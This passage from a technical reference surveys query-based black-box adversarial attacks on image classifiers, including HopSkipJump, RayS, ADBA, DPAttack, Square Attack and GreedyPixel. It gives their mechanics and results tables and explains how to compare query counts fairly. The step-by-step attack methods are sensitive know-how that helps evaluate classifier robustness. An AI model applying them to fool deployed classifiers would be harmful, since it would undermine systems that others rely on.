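whenever the sum is negative, so the nearest boundary lies in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The toy image from the first section had a margin of 0.30. Its first three pixels had slopes of −1.8, +0.9 and −0.9, and suppose that the fourth has no effect. Raising all four pixels together reaches the boundary at 0.30/1.8, or about 0.167. Lowering the second and raising the others reaches it at 0.083, within the limit of 0.10.

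The attacker measures R(d) by binary search. If a step of 1 gives a wrong label, the attacker tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to one part in 1,024, about a quarter of a brightness level, and 10,000 queries are enough to measure 1,000 directions. The method assumes that the line crosses the boundary only once. If it crosses several times, the search may find one of the farther crossings.

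### From the Boundary Attack to HopSkipJump

The 2018 Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and takes random steps along the decision boundary, keeping those that bring it closer to the original image. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that the attack needs many queries because it relies on random sampling and ignores what earlier queries revealed.

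The OPT attack instead estimates how R(d) changes as the direction changes, which takes a new binary search for every direction it tests. Its successor, Sign-OPT, needs only one query per test, for an image at the old distance along the new direction. If the classifier mislabels that image, the boundary is nearer in the new direction; otherwise, it is farther away. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 directions per step, which would take about 2,000 queries with binary searches.

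HopSkipJump estimates the gradient from labels at a point z on the boundary. It submits z + δu for B random directions u, with a small δ, and computes

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(z+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where φ is +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right. The attack takes a step in the direction v̂, deeper into the region of wrong labels, and then uses binary search to return to the boundary along the line towards the original image. It repeats this cycle until the image is close enough or the budget runs out.

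As noted earlier, using labels instead of scores lowers the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients by only about a fifth, so a label-only attacker needs about 57% more directions for equal accuracy. This holds only at the decision boundary, so the attacker first has to find an image there, usually far from the original, and has to return to the boundary after every step.

### QEBA's three subspaces

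QEBA is HopSkipJump with the random directions drawn from a smaller space. Li and colleagues tested three such spaces on 224-by-224 images, each with 9,408 dimensions instead of 150,528:

- The spatial version draws random values for a 56-by-56 image and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation.
- The frequency version combines low-frequency cosine patterns.
- The "intrinsic" version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. The data are 280,000 image gradients from five surrogate models.

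The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, measured on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, so each pair accounts for two percentage points. A mean squared change of 0.001 corresponds to an l2 length of about 12.3, and 0.0001 corresponds to about 3.9.

| Mean squared change allowed | Queries | HopSkipJump | Spatial | Frequency | Intrinsic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
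| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

At the tighter limit, QEBA does about as well with 10,000 queries as HopSkipJump with 20,000. This reduction of about half is consistent with the earlier cosine formula, since these subspaces roughly double the cosine of each 100-query estimate.

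The intrinsic version needs surrogate models and a lot of computation, but it does no better than enlarging a small random image. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients are too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions.

### RayS: flipping signs without measuring every direction

RayS searches for the direction with the smallest boundary distance, without estimating a gradient. Chen and Gu use the vertex argument to restrict the search to directions whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. The search flips blocks of signs in much the same order as SignHunter, from the whole vector down to single coordinates.

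RayS saves queries by using a one-query check to decide whether to search along a new direction. Let r be the smallest boundary distance so far. After flipping a block, RayS submits the image at distance r along the new direction. If the label is right, it undoes the flip and moves on. If the label is wrong, it runs a binary search between 0 and r to find the new distance.

On the toy image, measuring the all-plus direction takes ten queries and gives 0.167. The attack then tries flipping signs, and each flip takes one query. Flipping all the signs, the first half, the second half or the first pixel leaves the label at "cat", but flipping the second pixel changes it. The first query of the new binary search, at about 0.083, also gets a wrong label. This is within the limit, so the attack succeeds after 16 queries, compared with five for the score-based attack.

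Chen and Gu say that a direction that fails the check can only have a larger boundary distance. This is true if each line crosses the boundary once. Otherwise, a failed direction could still have an adversarial example at a shorter distance, and RayS would miss it. They also prove that, given enough queries, the single-coordinate version of the search ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, though, as with GreedyPixel, it may not be the best direction.

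The RayS paper compares its attack with earlier label-only attacks on 1,000 images per classifier, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The perturbation limit, epsilon, was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network: success | Mean / median queries | ImageNet ResNet-50: success | Mean / median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
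| OPT | 31.0% | 2,253 / 1,531 | 14.2% | 1,345 / 656 |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1% | 2,601 / 1,649 | 36.0% | 3,104 / 2,434 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 1,022 / 714 | 19.9% | 750 / 183 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 793 / 344 | 99.8% | 574 / 296 |

HopSkipJump's low median on ImageNet covers only the fifth of the images it attacked successfully, which were probably the easiest. Part of RayS's lead reflects the choice of an l-infinity limit. OPT and Sign-OPT were designed to minimise l2 distance, and Chen and Gu say that nobody had optimised HopSkipJump's l-infinity version for that limit. But HopSkipJump almost matches RayS's success rate on CIFAR-10, so the limit alone doesn't explain its failure on ImageNet. The number of coordinates may also matter, since 100 labels give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.02 on ImageNet.

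### ADBA: ranking two directions without measuring either

RayS measures the exact distance to the decision boundary along every direction that passes its check, but an attacker can find the better of two directions without knowing either distance. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compares two directions by looking for a distance at which one gets a wrong label and the other doesn't.

Suppose the smallest distance so far is 0.40, and flipping two neighbouring blocks gives two new directions with boundary distances of 0.30 and 0.12, which the attacker doesn't know. ADBA tests both directions at 0.40 and gets two wrong labels. It then tests both at 0.20 and gets a wrong label only for the second, so the second has the closer boundary. This takes four queries, while RayS would take about 20, with one check and nine halvings for each direction.

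If both directions give the right label at a distance of 0.40, ADBA rejects them after two queries. If both give a wrong label at 0.40 but the right one at 0.20, it tries a distance between 0.20 and 0.40.

The estimate of four queries comes from a short calculation. Let a be the probability that a direction's boundary lies within the tested distance, and assume that the two directions are independent and follow the same distribution. The test separates them if exactly one boundary lies within that distance, which has probability

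$$2a(1-a).$$

This is largest when a = ½, so the best distance to test is the median of the distribution. Each test then has an even chance of separating the directions, and the expected number of tests is

$$1\cdot\tfrac12 + 2\cdot\tfrac14 + 3\cdot\tfrac18 + \dots = 2,$$

with two queries each. The basic ADBA tests the midpoint of the remaining range, while a second version, ADBA-md, tests the estimated median. Most boundary distances lie towards the upper end of the range, so with the distribution that Wang, Zuo and colleagues fitted, the median is a little under three quarters of the current best distance.

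Independence is a strong assumption, because the two directions differ in only two blocks. ADBA-md averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison on six ImageNet classifiers, which the paper takes as support for its estimate of four. But these averages include rounds that end after two queries because one or both directions fail the first check, so comparisons in which both directions pass must take more queries than the averages suggest.

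ADBA also gives up some accuracy. In the example, it records a distance of 0.20 for a direction whose boundary is at 0.12. A later direction with a boundary at 0.18 passes the check at 0.20 and can replace the better one. Wang, Zuo and colleagues accept this because, in their preliminary experiments, comparing new directions with the current best took about twice as many queries and brought little improvement.

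Avoiding exact measurement reduced the total number of queries. With an epsilon of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, ADBA-md averaged 198 queries against VGG-19 and 686 against ResNet-50, compared with 470 and 1,244 for RayS. The median query counts were 115 and 273, compared with 295 and 721 for RayS. Both attacks succeeded on at least 98.8% of images. Choosing the median instead of the midpoint contributed less to the reduction than avoiding exact measurement did. On ResNet-50, it cut the queries per comparison from 4.6 to 3.5 but raised the number of comparisons from 169 to 198, so the total fell by only 11%.

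### Better starting directions

RayS and ADBA start with a list of plus signs, which makes the whole image brighter. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce DPAttack, which starts from a pattern derived from the image itself. DPAttack divides the image into small blocks and measures how much each cosine frequency varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same variation, converts the noise to pixels and keeps only the signs. Generating the pattern takes no queries.

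On a ResNet-50, the boundary lay at an average distance of 0.078 along these directions, compared with 0.354 along ADBA's starting direction and 0.363 along Gaussian noise. Simpler patterns did nearly as well, with randomly coloured squares averaging 0.091 and alternating runs of plus and minus averaging 0.108. Most of the gain therefore comes from starting with blocks of equal sign, as Square Attack does with its stripes, and using the image's own frequencies adds a little more.

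DPAttack then flips whole runs of same-sign coordinates from its starting pattern, which the fixed blocks in RayS and ADBA would break up. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search on ImageNet, depending on block size, instead of 150,528 coordinates. Unlike ADBA, DPAttack also stores a direction that passed the check alone and compares it with later ones.

Liu and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50 with an epsilon of 0.05. The table shows the version of DPAttack that chooses a block size for each image, and its query counts include the queries used to make that choice.

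| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At the largest budget, DPAttack averaged 180 queries, ADBA 249 and RayS 522, with medians of 39, 102 and 263. DPAttack's lead in success rate is greatest at 50 queries, as expected from a better start, and by 200 queries it is only four percentage points ahead of ADBA. Gaps of two or three points may be noise, since HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 23.0% to 21.0% when the budget rose from 3,000 to 5,000 queries. The advantage is also small on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries, ADBA on 45.0% and RayS on 44.5%.

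Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT under an l2 limit. It estimates the gradient of the boundary distance at a point slightly ahead, where the search has been heading, and uses the estimate to update both the search direction and the momentum. Xu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the gap to the smallest boundary distance shrinks with the square of the number of steps. A second version, PARS-OPT, includes the gradients of surrogate models among its test directions. They report that the two attacks together outperform 13 earlier ones on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

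### Finding one particular class

For a targeted attack, even finding a starting direction is hard, because most directions never reach the target class. *GuidedRay* measured how often directions reach it, using 5,000 images per dataset and 200 distances along each direction. It built each direction by subtracting the original image from a reference image and keeping only the signs. It compared directions built from an image of the target class with directions built from an image of some other class.

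| Dataset | Reference from another class | Reference from the target class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Taking the signs of a direction from a target-class image raises the chance of reaching that class about twentyfold on ImageNet, but nine in ten such directions still miss. The signs discard how much each coordinate differs, so the line usually doesn't pass through the reference image. *GuidedRay* therefore creates varied versions of its reference images and tests each resulting direction with one query. Once it finds a direction that reaches the target class, it continues with RayS's block search. It reports higher success rates than five other label-only attacks on all three datasets, at budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries.

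### What losing the scores costs

Chen and Gu compared label-only and score-based attacks on the same five CIFAR-10 models, all trained to resist attacks. Each attack used an epsilon of 0.031 and at most 40,000 queries per image. The table shows the share of 1,000 images that each model still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Training method | No attack | RayS (labels) | SignHunter (scores) | Square Attack (scores) | PGD, 100 steps (whole model) |
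| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 54.0% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 42.5% | 61.9% | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 44.5% | 67.3% | 55.3% | 70.4% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 69.0% | 75.3% |

On the first two models, an attacker who sees only labels does one to three percentage points worse. The choice of label-only method matters far more. With the same information and budget as RayS, HopSkipJump left the first model at 76.8% accuracy and Sign-OPT left it at 85.1%.

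On the other three models, RayS beats attacks that have more information, including white-box PGD. Chen and Gu argue that this happens because a loss computed from the scores can be a poor guide to which image is closest to being misclassified. Boundary distance avoids this problem because it depends only on where the label changes. The scores seem to mislead the attacker in these cases, much as masked gradients do.

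These results show what each attack achieves with a large budget, but not how many queries it needs. SignHunter and RayS can be roughly compared on query count, because they flip nearly the same blocks between the same two values and differ mainly in that SignHunter reads scores. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 at an epsilon of 0.05 with up to 10,000 queries, SignHunter averaged 129 queries in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, with a median of 39. RayS averaged 574 in Chen and Gu's, with a median of 296. RayS's mean was therefore 4.4 times SignHunter's, and its median 7.6 times. These ratios are uncertain, since RayS's average on a ResNet-50 ranges from 522 to 1,244 queries across the three papers that tested it at this epsilon.

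DPAttack has closed most of this gap. Its median of 39 queries equals SignHunter's, but its mean of 180 is about 40% higher. Square Attack still needs far fewer queries than any of these label-only attacks. On a ResNet-50 at the same epsilon, its mean is 73 and its median is 11.

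## How can query counts from different attacks be compared?

With an l2 perturbation limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries per image, SimBA-DCT averages 651 queries against an Inception-v3 and Square Attack averages 1,100. Both averages cover only successful attacks, so they are taken over different sets of images. SimBA-DCT, which adds low-frequency waves one at a time, fails on 35.5% of images, while Square Attack fails on 7.1%. Hard images on which only Square Attack succeeds raise its average but aren't counted in SimBA-DCT's.

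Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also averaged over the images that SimBA-DCT, Square Attack and Bandits all solved.

| Classifier | Attack | Failures | Mean, own successes | Mean, common successes | Median, own successes | Median, common successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | 564 | 552 |
| | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | 385 | 181 |
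| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 563 | 467 | 446 |
| | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 | 170 | 116 |
| VGG-16-BN | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452 | 421 | 360 | 332 |
| | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 217 | 109 | 80 |

On the common images, Square Attack needs a little over half as many queries as SimBA-DCT against each of the three networks. Its overall average on Inception-v3 is higher because it also includes harder images. SimBA-DCT's average barely changes when only the common images are counted, which suggests that they include nearly all of its successes. If so, the other 28% of images took Square Attack about 2,800 queries each on average.

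SimBA-DCT can hardly need that many queries for a success, because the l2 limit allows it about 625 accepted steps, which take roughly 900 queries if it accepts most of the directions it tries. Its average query count over successes therefore stays low however badly it does on hard images.

### Ten images, six conventions

Suppose two invented attacks, A and B, try the same ten images with a budget of 1,000 queries each. A dash marks a failure.

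| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 400 | – | – | – | – |
| B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | – |

Attack B solves nine images and A six. Which one needs fewer queries depends on the convention:

| Convention | A | B | Fewer queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over own successes | 100 | 217 | A |
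| Median over own successes | 45 | 90 | A |
| Mean over common successes | 100 | 75 | B |
| Median over common successes | 45 | 75 | A |
| Mean over all images, failures charged 1,000 | 460 | 295 | B |
| Median over all images, failures ranked last | 230 | 95 | B |

Using common successes compares the attacks on equally hard images, but it discards images 7 to 9, which only B solves. The result also depends on which other attacks are in the comparison. If a third attack solved only the first five images, the common set would lose image 6, and A would move ahead with a mean of 40 queries to B's 70, although neither attack had changed.

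A's one slow success, on image 6, doesn't affect its median, so the median over common successes still favours A.

Counting each failure as the full query budget keeps every image in the average, but makes the average depend on the budget. With a budget of 10,000 queries and no further successes, the means would be 4,060 for A and 1,195 for B. With a budget of 100, they would be 70 and 85, so A would have the lower mean even though it succeeded on five images and B on six.

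### Converting one average into another

If an attack has success rate s, a mean of m queries over its successes and a budget of Q, charging failures the full budget gives

$$\text{mean over all images} = s\,m + (1-s)\,Q.$$

For the Inception-v3 results, this is about 3,970 queries for SimBA-DCT and 1,730 for Square Attack.

The formula can also recover the average over successes from an average that includes failures. Gupta and colleagues count each failure as using the full query budget, and in their matched rerun on a ResNet-50, STROKE averaged 796 queries and IMPACT 839. Excluding failures reverses the ranking, with STROKE averaging about 646 queries and IMPACT about 437. IMPACT failed on 4.2% of the images and STROKE on 1.6%, so the success-only averages cover different images, which may explain part of the reversal.

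Zheng and colleagues compare how hard different classifiers are to attack by dividing the mean query count of successful attacks by the success rate. This counts each failure as if it used as many queries as an average success, although a failed attack often uses the whole budget. For the Inception-v3 results, the ratio is 1,009 for SimBA-DCT and 1,184 for Square Attack, so SimBA-DCT would still rank first.

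### Success-against-queries curves

A curve avoids the choice of convention. Let S(q) be the share of images that an attack solves within q queries. The height of the curve at the budget is the success rate, and the area above it is the mean with failures charged:

$$\text{mean over all images} = \sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}\bigl(1-S(q)\bigr).$$

In the ten-image example, A's curve is higher from 20 queries until B's catches up at 90, and B's is higher from 100 onwards. An attacker limited to 60 queries would choose A, and one limited to 500 would choose B.

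Curves also show when an average is typical of almost none of the images. In a test on 50 images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Tariolle and Yger found that the attack failed on 22 and succeeded on most of the others within 100 iterations. Only nine or ten images took between 100 and 5,000. Counting each failure as 10,000 iterations gives a mean of at least 4,400, far from what nearly all of the images needed.

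Reading a success-rate curve at a smaller query budget can be misleading if the attack's settings depend on its total budget. Square Attack, for example, shrinks its squares on a schedule scaled to the number of queries allowed. Its success rate after 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run may therefore differ from the success rate of a run with a 1,000-query budget.

For label-only attacks that start from an image with a wrong label, Zheng and colleagues instead plot the mean squared size of the perturbation against the number of queries.

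### What else has to match

Query counts from two attacks can be compared only if both attacks use the same norm and epsilon, and epsilon is small enough for their results to differ. When Zheng and colleagues varied epsilon for l-infinity score-based attacks on ImageNet, the best success rate at 1/255 was 31%. At 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%, so success rates at that epsilon are almost useless for ranking the other attacks.

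The classifiers have to match in more than architecture. Zheng and colleagues found ResNet-50 easier to attack than ViT-B/16 with most methods, while Tariolle and Yger found ViT-B/16 easier. The results may differ partly because a name like ResNet-50 specifies the architecture but not the trained weights. Image size also matters. Attacks failed more often when Zheng and colleagues shrank ImageNet images and kept the l-infinity limit the same.

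For targeted attacks, the choice of target can matter more than the choice of attack. Tariolle and Yger tested SimBA against a ResNet-50, and it succeeded on 79% of images when the target was the class ranked second on the original image, but on 14% when the target was a random wrong class.

Tuning can easily produce a small lead. When STROKE tried 50 candidates for each stroke instead of 10, its success rate on a ResNet-50 rose from 95.4% to 99.8%. That gain of 4.4 percentage points is larger than STROKE's 2.6-point lead over IMPACT in the matched rerun.

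The number of images limits how small a difference a test can detect. The standard error of a success rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 5 points with 100. Testing both attacks on the same images makes smaller differences detectable. Zheng and colleagues drew five sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class, and the attacks ranked in the same order on all five. Results for individual images varied widely.

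### What counts as a query?

Gupta and colleagues measure STROKE's budget in "candidate-evaluation rounds". In each round, the attack submits one candidate for every image still under attack, so a round uses one query per image. The count excludes the initial query on the unaltered image, but this makes little difference to averages in the hundreds.

The number of iterations can differ substantially from the number of queries. Tariolle and Yger gave SimBA and Square Attack 10,000 iterations each. A Square Attack iteration takes one query, but a SimBA iteration takes 1.4 to 1.5 on average, so SimBA had up to 15,000 queries. Despite this larger budget, SimBA had the lower success rate on every network. The budget for Bandits is harder to compare because Tariolle and Yger counted one query per iteration, although the original attack makes two per round.

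### Is it the search space or the loss?

Even when all of this matches, one attack may outperform another because it has a better loss function rather than a better search space. Tariolle and Yger tested this by changing an attack's objective while keeping the same set of possible perturbations.

Tariolle and Yger argue that SimBA wastes queries because it uses only the true class's probability, which can let the image drift towards one wrong class and then another. Their method, Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS), runs an attack normally for a few iterations, then makes the leading wrong class the target for the rest of the attack. Switching at any point from 5 to 500 iterations worked about equally well.

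The tests of OTS used 100 images against each of five ImageNet classifiers. SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits each ran normally, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target, the class that the normal attack eventually reached, for a total of 4,500 runs. Square Attack used a weaker loss than usual, which only lowers the true class's score. Its usual margin loss already tracks the highest-scoring wrong class.

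| Attack | ResNet-50: normal | ResNet-50: OTS | ResNet-50: oracle | All five: normal | All five: OTS | All five: oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Square Attack, without margin loss | 81% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 25% | 37% | 34% | 35% |

OTS raised SimBA's success rate on the ResNet-50 by 27 percentage points with the same set of directions. It did not help Bandits, and Tariolle and Yger attribute this to the attack already getting a direction from its gradient estimates. The Bandits result is a weak test because of the doubts about that attack's settings.

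The separate 15,000-iteration test of Square Attack on a ResNet-50 is more convincing. OTS raised the success rate from 85.0% to 98.0% under the weaker loss but left it at 98.7% under margin loss. (A rate of 98.7% is impossible with 100 images and probably means 74 out of 75, so the two losses may have faced different sets of images.)

The same experiment shows how a median can mislead. Under the weaker loss, OTS raised the median over successful attacks from 335 iterations to 756. Tariolle and Yger attribute the increase to 13 more images that OTS solved, all slowly. But adding 13 slow images to 85 moves the median up only six or seven places in the ranking, so OTS probably also took longer on some images that the normal attack had solved.

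SimBA and the usual version of Square Attack differ in both search space and loss, so these results matter for any comparison between them. When both use OTS, Square Attack still leads on the ResNet-50, by 94% to 70%. This lead is better evidence for its search method than its lead over ordinary SimBA.

### What happens when researchers rerun attacks

The IMPACT paper reported an average of 1,044 queries on a ResNet-50 with 2% of the image altered, 31% more than STROKE's average. Gupta and colleagues took the figures for their main comparison from that paper. In the matched rerun, IMPACT needed only 5% more queries than STROKE, and its success rate was almost the same as before.

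Patch-RS changed in the other direction on ViT-B/16, from a published average of 1,524 queries to 2,915 in the rerun, even though its success rate rose from 91.8% to 94.3%. Gupta and colleagues call their reruns broadly consistent with the published results, which is fair for the success rates but not for this query count.

Zheng and colleagues' BlackboxBench runs all its query-based attacks from one code base. It tests targeted and untargeted attacks under l2 and l-infinity limits and averages query counts over successful attacks only. Most attacks run under both norms, which puts those designed for only one at a disadvantage.

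On a ResNet-50, Square Attack was the best of the score-based random searches, and SignHunter was the best of the attacks that Zheng and colleagues classify as gradient estimators. MCG and PRGF, which use surrogate models, outperformed both. Most score-based attacks published before 2022 improved either the success rate or the query count, but not both. Among label-only attacks, the surrogate-based CISA performed best, and RayS was the best random search.

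Zheng and colleagues say that four surrogate-based attacks, including MCG, beat the others at every epsilon, but Square Attack matched MCG at 31% at the smallest epsilon. Song and colleagues found that MCG did much worse on transformers than on a ResNet-50, so the ranking may also depend on the target model.

Their tests of defences show why query counts and success rates should be considered together. Adversarial training lowered success rates but left query counts about the same, while a defence that adds random noise mainly raised query counts. Query counts changed little under adversarial training partly because the average excludes images on which the attack failed.

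Suya and colleagues reran a comparison in which one attack had more information than the other. ODS-RGF, the attack from *Diversity can be Transferred*, gets its search directions from surrogate models and had beaten Square Attack, which uses none. In the rerun, they added the same four surrogates to Square Attack in the simplest way, first trying adversarial examples built on the surrogates and then running Square Attack only on the images where these failed.

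| Attack | Success | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogate examples first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

If the remaining images were of average difficulty for Square Attack, the surrogate examples alone must have succeeded on about 95% of the images. ODS-RGF's advantage over Square Attack came from having surrogates, not from using them better.

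A new attack should also be compared with attacks that use less information. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks where only the top class's score is available, and it clearly outperformed the previous best method for that setting. But SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, mostly outperformed both.

They recommend reporting local running time alongside queries, because equal numbers of iterations can require very different amounts of computation. In a test of transfer attacks, MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of iterations, but it ran almost twice as fast and was ahead after equal time. Running time matters less to an attacker who pays for each query, but it may matter more than query count to a researcher testing a local model.

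### A checklist for reading a results table

- Read the success rate and the query budget before any average.
- Find out which images the average covers and how it treats failures. If two papers differ, convert one average with the formula above.
- Prefer a success-against-queries curve, or success rates at several budgets.
- Check that the norm, epsilon, model weights, image size and choice of targets match. For a sparse attack, check whether the area limit applies to every image.
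- Compare what each attacker can see, including surrogates and any queries used to train them.
- Convert iterations or rounds into queries to the target.
- Check whether the attacks use the same loss before crediting the search space.
- See who ran and tuned the competing attacks, and whether the test used enough images to detect the reported difference.

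## How much does a larger query budget raise the success rate?

GreedyPixel succeeds on 60.0% of full-size ImageNet images with a budget of 20,000 queries and on 99.9% with 400,000. The attack works through pixels one at a time, trying eight colours at each. Wang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images at each of three sizes, with an epsilon of 4/255. The last two columns of the table, and the calculations below that use them, are original to this reference.

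| Image size | Budget | Success | Mean queries | Mean ÷ success rate | Success if the chance per query were constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 92.6% | 1,863 | 2,012 | 91.8% |
| | 10,000 | 99.6% | 1,993 | 2,001 | 99.3% |
| | 15,000 | 100.0% | 1,997 | 1,997 | 99.9% |
| | 20,000 | 100.0% | 1,997 | 1,997 | 100.0% |
| 64×64 (ImageNet) | 10,000 | 94.9% | 2,687 | 2,831 | 96.4% |
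| | 20,000 | 98.8% | 2,957 | 2,993 | 99.9% |
| | 50,000 | 99.7% | 3,108 | 3,117 | 100.0% |
| | 100,000 | 100.0% | 3,259 | 3,259 | 100.0% |
| 224×224 (ImageNet) | 20,000 | 60.0% | 13,152 | 21,920 | 59.7% |
| | 50,000 | 89.2% | 19,598 | 21,971 | 89.7% |
| | 100,000 | 98.1% | 21,816 | 22,239 | 98.9% |
| | 200,000 | 99.6% | 22,617 | 22,708 | 100.0% |
| | 400,000 | 99.9% | 23,003 | 23,026 | 100.0% |

The CIFAR-10 rows imply that the means count each failed image at the full budget. GreedyPixel makes the same queries whatever its budget, so a larger budget only lets it continue on the images it hasn't solved. If the means covered only successes, the 926 images solved with a budget of 5,000 would have used 1,863 queries each on average, or about 1.73 million in total. With a budget of 15,000, all 1,000 images were solved, using 1.997 million queries. The other 74 images would then have needed only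 about 3,700 queries each on average, which is impossible because they had already failed with 5,000. If each failure counts as 5,000 queries, those 74 images needed about 6,800 each, which is possible.

### A steady price per success

Dividing the mean number of queries per image by the success rate gives the number of queries used per success, including those used in failed attacks. For the 224-pixel images, this number stays between 21,900 and 23,000 as the budget grows twentyfold.

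A constant chance of success per query produces this pattern. If every query solves an unsolved image with probability c, the share solved within q queries is S(q) = 1 − (1 − c)^q. The mean with failures charged is the area above the success curve, so

$$\text{mean} = \sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}(1-c)^q = \frac{1-(1-c)^Q}{c} = \frac{S(Q)}{c}.$$

The mean number of queries divided by the success rate is therefore 1/c at every budget. The last column of the table assumes 2,000, 3,000 and 22,000 queries per success for the three image sizes. The predicted success rates are within a percentage point of the actual ones for CIFAR-10, and also for the 224-pixel images at all five budgets.

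GreedyPixel needs a fixed number of queries to succeed on a given image, so the constant chance of success describes the collection of images. In every 1,000 queries, the attack succeeds on about 4.4% of the remaining 224-pixel images. This share seems to stay constant because two effects roughly cancel. The attack succeeds on the easy images first, which lowers the share, but each remaining image gets closer to misclassification as its loss drops, which raises it.

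The model fits less well at the largest query budgets. With 100,000 queries, it predicts that 11 of the 1,000 images remain unsolved, but 19 did. With 200,000, it predicts that none remain, but four did. The next table shows how many queries these last images took.

| Budget raised from | To | Additional images solved | Additional queries per additional success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 50,000 | 292 | 22,100 |
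| 50,000 | 100,000 | 89 | 24,900 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 15 | 53,400 |
| 200,000 | 400,000 | 3 | 128,700 |

As Wang and colleagues conclude, raising the query limit increases the success rate by less and less, and by very little beyond 100,000 queries. But the attack stops as soon as it succeeds on an image, so fewer images use the extra queries too. Up to a limit of 100,000, an additional success takes hardly more queries than the first ones did.

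Even 400,000 queries fall just short of one full pass over a 224-pixel image, so the attack reached 99.9% without trying any pixel twice.

### Image size

With 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel succeeds on every CIFAR-10 image, 98.8% of the 64×64 images and 60.0% of the 224×224 images. At the largest budgets, the mean query count corresponds to visiting about 250 pixels (24%) in a 32×32 image, 410 (10%) in a 64×64 image and 2,900 (6%) in a 224×224 image.

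Between the two ImageNet sizes, the number of pixels rises by a factor of 12, but the mean number of queries rises by only a factor of 7. The expected rise is even smaller if the loss is linear and the gradient has the same length at both sizes and is spread evenly over the pixels. The slope at each pixel is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pixels, so the attack needs 3.5 times as many pixels for the same reduction in loss. This estimate may be too low because the gradients differ in length. Wang and colleagues cropped the images to get the smaller size, so the classifier also saw different content.

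### Square Attack's fast start

On a ResNet-50 at an epsilon of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. If every query had the same chance of success, the median would be about 69% of the mean, or 51 queries, so the chance must have varied.

The attack succeeds on half of the images within 11 queries. Since the overall mean is 73, the other half must average between 135 and 145. If the first 11 queries fail, the attack therefore needs about 130 more on average, compared with 73 for a new image, because the failures suggest that the image is a hard one. For GreedyPixel on 224-pixel images, failure after 20,000 queries is much weaker evidence of difficulty, since the attack then needs about 24,600 more on average, compared with 23,000 for a new image.

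### Choosing a budget for an evaluation

Andriushchenko and colleagues call 10,000 queries per image the standard budget. Whether that is enough depends on the attack. At 22,000 queries per success, GreedyPixel would succeed on only about 37% of the 224-pixel images within 10,000 queries, and an evaluator who stopped there would greatly overestimate the classifier's robustness. In the test described earlier, Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images on a ResNet-50 with the same epsilon and budget. An evaluator who has GreedyPixel results and time for another test would learn more from running Square Attack than from increasing GreedyPixel's budget fortyfold.

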